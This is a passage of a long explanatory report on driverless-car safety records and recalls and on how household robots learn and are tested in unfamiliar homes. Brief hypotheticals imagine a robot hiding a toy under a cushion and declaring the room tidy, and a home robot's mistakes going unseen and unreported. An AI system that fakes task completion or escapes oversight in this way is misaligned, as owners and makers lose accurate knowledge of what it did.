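Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but Tesla redacts almost everything that would help outsiders interpret those crashes. Even a record with no injury crashes over the 380,000 unsupervised miles Tesla had reached by July 2026 would be weak evidence of safety. If Waymo's benchmark for Austin applies, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and would have none more than a quarter of the time.

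Amazon's Zoox reported five crashes with injuries between August and mid-March, some of them with a test driver aboard. In one, a Zoox car ran into another car's open door. In another, a scooter rider who had entered a crossing against the light swerved and hit the back of the Zoox. Without knowing how many miles the cars drove, nobody can say whether five is a lot.

Cruise, General Motors' former driverless subsidiary, is a good reason not to take a company's safety on trust. Its cars had 41 crashes in driverless operation that people would probably have reported to the police, but it never published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle threw her into its path. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the business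 the following year.

The largest gap in the evidence is in China. Apollo Go, the taxi service of the technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, which would be enough for a useful estimate of its injury rate. But the Chinese government publishes no crash data, and Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about driverless cars crashing or getting into difficulty. Apollo Go could be as safe as Waymo or considerably less safe, and so could WeRide and Pony.ai, which are now taking their taxis abroad.

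## Where driverless cars still fail, and how slowly their limits widened

Waymo's cars rarely hurt anyone, but in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly broke basic traffic rules. They drove past school buses that were letting children off and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company had already been working on driverless cars since 2009, and its cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025.

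### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm.

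A news report about this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to open an inquiry on 17 October. The regulator thought other incidents were very likely because the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

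In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its defect notice to the regulator, NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how they predicted what other road users meant to do. As a result, the software in a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. The software had detected the bus and the need to stop, but it wrongly put the rule against blocking the bus ahead of the rule to stop for it.

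Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to visit a garage. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so that is about one citation for every 1.5 million miles, a distance that would take an ordinary American roughly a century to drive. The police don't catch every violation, so the true rate was higher. Even so, a fault this rare is very hard to find with test drivers, though it turns up within weeks in a large fleet.

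The violations continued after the fix. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026. The districts in both cities asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's recent fix, which changed how the car ranks its priorities, couldn't have prevented this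 incident, though to a bystander it would have looked like the same fault.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate and what caused the later school bus incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The rate could still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty release had been widely used for only about two months before the fix, and the regulator may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards, with more cars on the road. Outsiders cannot check this because the regulator keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, although schools were on holiday for more than two of those months.

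### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after it opened its first driverless service. In April 2026, one car in Phoenix on the 11th and five on the 19th drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned road works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

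The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to cars sometimes failing to recognise a construction zone and sometimes giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause is much like the school-bus fault. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described the return as just beginning.

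Even after the fix, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

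California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

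Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers puts each at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to stay off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume the officer was still there. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

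At the end of November the freeway service was still suspended. Waymo was continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

### Why the injury figures miss this

Waymo's injury record is still as good as it looked, because most of these failures hurt nobody. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents behind the December recall or in the closed freeway lanes that autumn. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so a crash in one of those lanes would not have counted.

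Counting the incidents behind the two freeway recalls would hardly have changed Waymo's average. There were at least 24 incidents. If each had injured somebody, adding 24 crashes to Waymo's 182 would have reduced its advantage over human drivers from 82 per cent to about 80. The company would still have had an excellent record, even with two dozen road workers, passengers or other drivers hurt in crashes that traffic cones are supposed to prevent.

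The law makes drivers wait at a stopped school bus because a child can appear too late for anyone to stop. Waymo pointed out in its school-bus filing that its cars' sensors were working normally as the cars passed the buses, so a car could still have braked for a child. It probably would have braked sooner than a distracted person, but sensors can't see through a bus. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

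Human drivers break these rules too, as the five drivers in Austin did, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Waymo's cars may well pass them less often than people do, but there is no published benchmark for this comparable to the one for injuries.

Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent of each other, unlike Waymo's. If one driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably get it right. Waymo's cars run the same software, so five made the same kind of mistake on one day in Phoenix and seven did in the Bay Area. A fleet of household robots would have the same weakness. One bad update could make thousands of them put the same wrong item in the oven.

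### From demonstration to paid rides

The failures came at the end of a long, much-delayed expansion. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel. Even after this convincing demonstration, Waymo took another five years to open its Phoenix service to the public.

The people running the industry expected it to go much faster.

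| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, invited its first public riders in April 2017, with a person at the wheel |
| August 2016 | Ford: a driverless ride-hailing service in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, shut down in October 2022 |
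| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within the first two years of production, from about 2020 | Waymo had about 4,500 driverless cars of all kinds in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

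Brin came closest, if a ride with a safety driver counts. The others had access to their own companies' test results and still missed by years, although they also had investors to impress. Waymo's forecast had the same number of cars as its current plan, which Stumpf reported as 20,000 by the end of 2027. To meet that plan, Waymo would have to multiply its fleet by about four and a half in thirteen months.

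Ford's project ended before it had a driverless service, whereas Cruise lost one that was already running. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. In the dragging accident of 2 October, the Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was supposed to get out of traffic after a side impact, so it pulled over with the woman underneath it.

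The manoeuvre that dragged her was therefore the Cruise car's safe fallback. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but it was harmful here because the car had not correctly detected what had happened. A robot with arms could make the same sort of error if it were designed to let go of whatever it is holding whenever it detects a fault. That would be fine with a sock, but it could injure someone the robot was helping out of a chair.

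California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later the company, which had been starting up in several southern cities, stopped driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The company might have survived the crash if it had not also lost the trust of the regulators whose permission it needed.

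### One city after another

Waymo has generally expanded by repeating the same steps in each new city. People first drive the cars to build a detailed map. Specialists then sit behind the wheel while the software drives. Next, employees ride with nobody at the wheel, followed by selected members of the public and eventually anyone with the app. The service area starts small and grows. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. Another state agency decides whether the company may charge for rides. Arizona required much less, which helps explain why Waymo began there.

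Waymo now expands to new cities much faster. It took nearly three years to go from opening in Phoenix to offering paid driverless rides in San Francisco, its second city, in August 2023. It reached most of the places it serves today in the next three years or slightly more. Potter counts 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas. The difference may come from how each groups neighbouring cities.

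The recall filings also give a rough measure of the fleet's growth, from 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to 4,488 eleven months later, or 46 per cent. The first figure covers only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the second also includes the sixth. These cars provide more than half a million paid rides a week, or about 16 per car per day.

Adding a new kind of road has been much slower than adding cities. Waymo was in business for five years before it took the public onto freeways, and a year later it had withdrawn from them twice. A new city has unfamiliar streets, but most of what happens on them also happens elsewhere. The cars' mistakes are more dangerous on a freeway because traffic moves fast and stopping in a lane is a poor fallback. This makes freeways difficult even though they have fewer kinds of road user than city streets and no oncoming traffic in the same lanes.

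### Steady repairs and new exceptions

Waymo's quick repair of the first school-bus fault gives some support to the view that driving methods will carry over to robots. Waymo had updated every affected car eight weeks after the first known incident, and the installation itself took twelve days. No government could retrain several thousand human drivers that fast. Incidents have also increased partly because the cars drive more. They drove about four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in October 2025, so they would meet any given rare situation twice as often even with the same software.

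The freeway record suggests instead that each widening of the limits exposes new failures. Waymo had far more data, money and experience than any robot company has, and it was adding a new setting to a task it already did well. Its cars still entered closed lanes, even after a recall meant to stop them. Other recalls also involved ordinary obstacles. In 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had hit chains and gates (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*). In May 2026 it recalled others because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Going from tidying the living room to cooking would be a much larger change for a household robot than turning onto a freeway is for a car.

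The school bus case fits this pattern less well, because Waymo's own update introduced the first fault on streets where its cars already drove. It better supports Koopman's warning that a good average may not apply to new software.

On balance, the record suggests that rare situations will delay household robots more than they will stop them. Waymo kept these failures from becoming disasters partly because it could narrow its limits again. It stopped driving on freeways in five markets within days and still had a large business on city streets. This is consistent with the bounded-task view, and a robot maker could do the same by switching off cooking while it fixed a fault. But the remaining chores would have to be worth the robot's price.

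Many outsiders also watched Waymo's cars. School buses in Austin carry cameras, police officers write citations, and a passer-by can film a taxi on a closed road. A robot working in an empty house has no witnesses. If it left a gas ring on for ten minutes and then turned it off, its owner might never find out, and the manufacturer would know only if the robot recorded and reported the mistake.

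## Whether robots can learn to work in homes they have not seen

Robot makers need recordings both to teach their machines and to catch mistakes, and recordings are much easier to get from cars than from homes. Driving produces them as a by-product, but people who wash dishes don't normally record how their hands move. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At an average of 15 miles an hour (an illustrative speed), that is roughly 270,000 hours a week. The fleet would therefore take about two weeks to match the half a million hours of manual work in one of the largest robot datasets as of April 2026.

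### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, whose plan for narrow robots is a response to this shortage, put a number on it in 2025. His 100,000 years is the time a person would need to read and view the text and images that train a large vision-language model. The estimate is easy to reproduce for text. Suppose a model learns from 15 trillion tokens and a token averages three quarters of a word, which makes about 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through 131 million words a year and finish in about 86,000 years. (These inputs are illustrative.)

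The largest set of remote-control recordings Goldberg knew of was about one year long and took many people and robots almost a year to make. At that pace, he wrote, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as ChatGPT. He was illustrating the size of the problem, since he does expect general-purpose robots eventually. But in an interview with UC Berkeley News, which The Robot Report published, he said he didn't expect robot surgeons or butlers within ten years.

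The assumption about pace was out of date within months. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist, a start-up that trains models for robots of various shapes, announced that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recorded manual work, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". By April 2026 it had more than 500,000 hours (57 years), according to its *GEN-1*.

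Figure, the humanoid maker, is collecting faster still. Its app, Index, pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. In August 2026 the app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), and a month later Figure gave the rate as 35 minutes. That is about 2,100 years of video a year. At that rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years' worth in 48 years, or in less than six if the rate doubled every year. The August rate is believable because it equals about seven hours a week for each of the app's 44,000 weekly users. However, Figure can use only part of the video because it throws out duplicates and poor footage.

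Even remote control could close the gap in principle. A hundred thousand years is 877 million hours, which would cost about $17.5 billion in wages at $20 an hour, less than twice what General Motors spent on Cruise. But nobody is likely to try it, because it would take 100,000 full-time operators, each with a robot, more than four years.

It is less clear whether a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg thinks it needs more, because moving through the physical world is more complex than writing about it. On the other hand, much of a language model's training data, such as plots of novels and tax law, is irrelevant to a robot that folds towels. Most developers also start from a model that has already learned general knowledge from the web, such as what a plate is and where people keep plates, so they need robot data mainly to teach movement.

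The unit of measurement is also rather arbitrary. In an hour, a reader takes in about 15,000 words, while a robot that receives new commands 50 times a second receives 180,000 sets of commands. Most of those commands barely differ from the previous ones, so this doesn't prove that an hour of robot data is worth more than an hour of reading. Nobody knows how many hours of one are equivalent to an hour of the other. Although Goldberg's number is a good description of how little robot data existed in 2025, it is a poor guide to how much a robot needs.

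### Where the recordings come from

Goldberg's strictest assumption is that robots can learn only from video paired with a robot's own motion commands. Remote control is the most direct way to collect it, because the robot logs every joint angle while its cameras film the scene. It is also slow, since operators usually can't feel what the gripper touches, they see the scene badly, and the robot lags behind their movements. As a result, Generalist says, the recordings show slower, clumsier work than people do with their own hands.

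Generalist collects training data without using a robot. Its workers wear "data hands", pincers that record small movements and what the wearer sees, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. The wearer works at a natural speed and feels resistance through the pincers, and the device records movements that a robot gripper of the same shape could copy. The data don't include the movements of the robot's arms, so the model still has to learn those.

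Ordinary first-person video is cheaper, and a market for it has developed quickly. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure also tried buying video, but suppliers couldn't provide enough variety or quality, so it built Index. By August it had paid contributors $15 million. Hadid (2026) reports in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* on people who earn money by recording their own housework. Shao (2026) describes in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* a start-up, Memories.ai, that gives gig workers cameras and says its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

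Simulation supplies almost unlimited data, but of doubtful quality. Figure used only simulation to train the software that keeps its robot balanced, running more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. Even at real speed, that many environments would produce 100,000 years of practice in six months. Simulation works for walking, but when a robot handles objects, Goldberg says, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether it carries a glass of water or drops it, and simulators don't model friction and contact that accurately.

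| Source | Size of a large collection | What an extra hour costs | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a robot | About 8,800 hours (2025) | An operator's time and a robot's | Natural speed and a sense of touch |
| Wearable pincers | Over 500,000 hours (April 2026) | A worker's time and a cheap device | The robot's own arms and body |
| First-person video | About 50,000 hours arriving a day (September 2026) | A payment to whoever does the chore | Exact movements and forces |
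| Simulation | As much as the computers can run | Computing time | Accurate friction and contact |
| Robots at work | About 193,000 hours at Ambi (2025) | Little, since customers pay | Anything the robots can't do yet |

The cheapest data, recordings of people, are the least like what a robot has to produce. Two companies have run roughly the right experiment to test whether they help anyway. Generalist first trained a model only on recordings from its wearable devices, then gave it about an hour of robot data for each task. It averaged 99 per cent on tasks such as packing phones and folding boxes, while a model without the first stage of training averaged 19 per cent. Figure got a similar, though smaller, benefit from Index in unfamiliar homes. Both companies still needed some robot data for each task, but human recordings seem to reduce the amount a great deal. This counts against Goldberg's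 view that video is too unreliable for robots to learn from.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

The best-documented model for unfamiliar homes is Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). The developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it on robot recordings to produce movements as well. Their robot has two arms with simple grippers, a body that moves up and down, and a wheeled base.

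Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen. The model receives images from four cameras, the current positions of the joints, and the instruction. It writes itself a short note, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses the note and the latest images to produce a brief burst of movement, in the form of 18 or 19 target numbers for the arms, grippers, body and wheels, which it can update 50 times a second. After a while it looks again and writes another note. In symbols, if *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* the instruction, *s* the note and *a* the movement, the model computes

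π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*).

The right-hand factor is the probability of choosing a certain next step, given the scene and the instruction. The left-hand factor is the probability of a certain movement, given the scene and that step. The instruction affects the movement only through the chosen step, so if the chosen step is to wipe a worktop still covered in plates, the robot will try to do it.

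Movements need different treatment from words, because a word comes from a fixed list and a joint can take any position. There may also be several good movements with nothing good between them. A hand can reach round the left of a vase or the right, but the average of the two goes through the vase. π0.5 deals with this by starting from random numbers and turning them into a movement in ten small corrections, a method called flow matching. In training, the developers mix a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω* to get

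*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*,

where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network sees the mixture and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, it starts with pure noise and follows those directions until it has a clean movement, which might go left or right but shouldn't split the difference.

Simple controllers in the motors then carry out the commands. π0.5 has no separate path planner or collision detector to check them. Waymo's engineers would probably not put this system in a car. Such a design is easier to justify in a slow robot with light arms, if people keep their distance.

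Other models divide the work differently. Figure's *Helix* has a slow network that interprets the scene and the goal, and a fast one that issues movements 200 times a second. A later version adds the balance network underneath. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a language model of four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) with a movement network of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

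All of these models learn mainly by imitation. The weakness of this method is that demonstrations show a skilled person succeeding, so they contain few examples of the situations a robot's own mistakes lead to. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, which also learns from its own practice by reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the actions that led to success. On some of the hardest tasks this roughly halved the failure rate. Generalist also uses reinforcement learning, and says that it helps its robots work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

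### Three homes, then thirty

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials for each task. Most tasks took two to five minutes. The scores gave partial credit, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50 per cent. π0.5 did well in all three homes by this measure, but a good score doesn't mean that it finished every task. Physical Intelligence did the scoring, and the main account of the trials doesn't mention whether anyone stepped in to help.

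In a second, more informative experiment, the developers trained versions of the model on the same amount of household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes. The robot's household recordings came to only about 400 hours, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the main stage of training came from elsewhere, such as other robots and the web. When the developers removed the other robots' data, performance fell sharply.

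For a few tidying tasks, training in about a hundred homes may be enough for a robot to work in a new home about as well as in a familiar one. But that is an average, and rare cases also matter. A hundred homes might not include a glass staircase, a parrot or someone who keeps medicine in a biscuit tin. Waymo's cars still made mistakes around school buses and closed freeway lanes after driving far more than 100 million miles.

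Figure ran a larger and stricter trial in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5, which had no data from any of the homes. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains the rules. The model had trained on each of the three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new. Figure used one fixed version of the model per chore and gave no partial credit. An attempt counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety or the robot ran out of time.

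| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes in 140 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Place the pillows and spread the duvet over the bed | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 in a basket | 56 | 40% |

*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials in total, or 56 per cent. A model with the same design and task data, but no training on Index, succeeded in 9 per cent of trials. No test chore made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, so the improvement didn't come from training on thousands of hours of a single chore such as towel folding. This is good evidence that recordings of people help a robot work in a home it has not seen, and it weakens Brooks's argument against Figure's plan to learn from video.

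However, the model behind the 9 per cent result is a weak baseline because it started from random numbers, whereas π0.5 and Figure's own previous model started from networks already trained on web data. The experiment shows that Index is much better than no earlier training, but not how much better it is than the usual training on web data.

The homes may also have been easier than most. The writer for 极客公园 thought they looked like thirty well-lit show flats. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which staff scatter the toys and a person hands the robot the basket. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video. That can't include every trial, because the four towels took more than five minutes in one clip, and 140 trials at that speed would last nearly 12 hours. On the other hand, 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) describes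 the evaluation as blind, which presumably means that the scorers didn't know which model was running. Figure also published a 40 per cent success rate, which a company that wanted only to look good would be unlikely to do.

Figure also compared the new model with its predecessor, which had trained on data from the place where it was tested. The new model did about as well in unfamiliar homes, with half as much task data. Physical Intelligence had found much the same with a model trained on data from 104 locations. If a robot does no better in a home it has trained in, unfamiliarity can't explain most of its failures, and it would probably drop toys and crumple towels in its own laboratory too.

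### A hundred robots in China, and who keeps score

The Chinese company GigaAI says it has started putting its robots into more homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the first 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots had entered household testing by June 2026. The S1 has wheels and two arms. In a model flat of about 150 square metres in Wuhan, one robot fetched bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes, while another took clothes from a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

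The robots had trained in that flat for almost a month, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar homes. Shen and Du write for the state-run *Global Times*, and most of their account comes from the company or other Chinese media. They give no success rate and don't say whether operators could take over. They do report that some customers of robot housekeeping services waited more than five minutes for a robot to tidy four books and more than ten for it to fold one garment. GigaAI planned to open its trials to ordinary households, including some with children and elderly people, in the third quarter of the year. Results from those homes would be much better evidence than another demonstration in the model flat.

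In all three cases, the developer or a newspaper relying on the developer reported the results. Nobody seems to have independently checked home robots the way the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked Waymo's cars. An outside trial would be quite cheap. It would need a few dozen ordinary homes and a fixed list of chores, though it may be difficult to find a company willing to lend its robot to outsiders.

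Simulated homes allow a fairer contest, because every team gets the same rooms and the organisers do the scoring. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers ran, teams had to complete 50 long household tasks in simulation after training on 10,000 demonstrations. The winning team adapted π0.5 and scored 26 per cent, with credit for partly finished tasks. The score reflects unaided work, because nobody can step in to help a simulated robot. The tasks were also harder than tidying toys. But the entries predate π0.7 and Helix 2.5, and inaccurate friction in a simulator can make a task harder or easier than it would be in a real kitchen.

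### Thirty steps in a row

The low scores on long chores arise partly because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a chore has 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the chore with probability 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, the probability falls to 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. To finish the chore 99 per cent of the time, the robot must fail no more than about one step in 3,000.

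Figure's results look better and less surprising when measured per object. If the robot was equally likely to fail on each of the 14 toys, a 40 per cent success rate for the whole room means it handled about 94 per cent of the toys correctly. By the same calculation, a 62 per cent success rate for all four towels means about 89 per cent for each towel. To clear the room nine times in ten, the robot would have to fail on fewer than one toy in 130, instead of about one in 16.

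Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, criticised these results, saying that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's robot had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. As 极客公园 points out, one garment is a much smaller test than four towels and a basket. By the same sum, though, a robot with Sunday's success rate would fold four garments in a row 96 per cent of the time, still far above Figure's 62 per cent. This calculation doesn't allow for the difficulty of walking around an unfamiliar home, which may explain some of the gap.

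But the multiplication is too pessimistic about a robot that can notice a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a step works and *d* the chance that the robot notices if it doesn't. If the robot gets one more try whenever it notices, and the retry is as likely to work as the original attempt, each step succeeds with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

With *p* at 95 per cent and *d* at 90 per cent, that comes to 99.3 per cent.

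| Success per attempt | 30 steps, no retries | Notices half its failures | Notices 90% | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| 99% | 74% | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |

A robot that notices and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes finishes more chores than one that makes a fifth as many mistakes but corrects none. This is one reason to expect faster progress than success rates on single steps suggest. Helix 2.5 already corrects some of its mistakes. When it failed to grasp a toy, it tried again from another angle, and it sometimes stepped back, shifted its feet or walked round to the other side of a bed. Generalist's robot can put down a washer that has slipped in its grip and pick it up again, or use its other hand.

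(Figure's per-toy rate of 94 per cent already includes such retries, so it is wrong to apply the bonus to it a second time.)

Retrying can't fix every failure, because some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. Failures also tend to repeat, since their cause may still be present. If the camera can't distinguish a black sock from a black rug, the tenth attempt will fail like the first. The robot also has to recognize what the finished job should look like, which depends more on understanding than on dexterity. It may mistakenly classify a room as tidy after hiding the last toy under a cushion.

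Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, thinks that imitation can't supply this understanding and that Figure's 56 per cent proves it. In his view, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place. Few people would meet that standard when making an unfamiliar bed, and Helix 2.5 clearly did transfer some skill to homes it had never seen. But his complaint has some merit. A model that has learned to link images with movements may repeat a failed movement because it doesn't represent why the movement failed.

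General-purpose AI models may be better at working in unfamiliar homes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which OpenAI's Astra, which was not built specifically for robots, beat the best specialised models at manipulating objects. According to 极客公园, GPT-6 impressed roboticists by trying something, looking at the result and revising its approach. However, in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' own tests, Anthropic's models behaved well when they read about everyday situations but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations.

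### From half the time to nearly always

Progress since early 2025 has been fast. In about 17 months, published trials went from three homes, scored with partial credit, to thirty homes, scored without it. They also went from robots on wheels to one that has to keep its balance while it makes a bed. However, the trials differ too much to treat as a single trend. Nobody has published the success rates of one company's successive models on the same chores in the same unfamiliar homes.

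Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest amount eight times the smallest, and found that each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. It predicted the error at the largest amount almost exactly from the results at the three smaller amounts. This kind of predictable improvement persuaded investors to put large sums into language models, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing because of it. But customers care about whether the robot succeeds in their homes, and Figure has reported success rates there only with Index and without it. Nobody outside the company can tell whether another doubling would raise the success rate from 56 per cent to 60 or to 80.

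The number of chores robots can attempt may grow faster than their reliability. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports the "first signs" of a model combining old skills to do new things, such as using a kitchen appliance that wasn't in its training data. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* describes a Generalist robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then swept with a banana when researchers swapped it for the brush. The same model will attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Goldberg's model, in which narrow robots slowly acquire neighbouring skills, didn't predict anything like this. However, the companies chose these examples, and the robots may fail at the new tasks they attempt.

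The best success rates come from narrower tests. Generalist's robots folded 86 T-shirts and packed blocks more than 1,800 times without a failure. A run of *n* attempts with no failures gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is less than 3.5 per cent for the shirts and less than 0.2 per cent for the blocks, provided that Generalist didn't pick its best runs. But the robots were repeating the same task at a workbench, and Generalist says that some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99 per cent.

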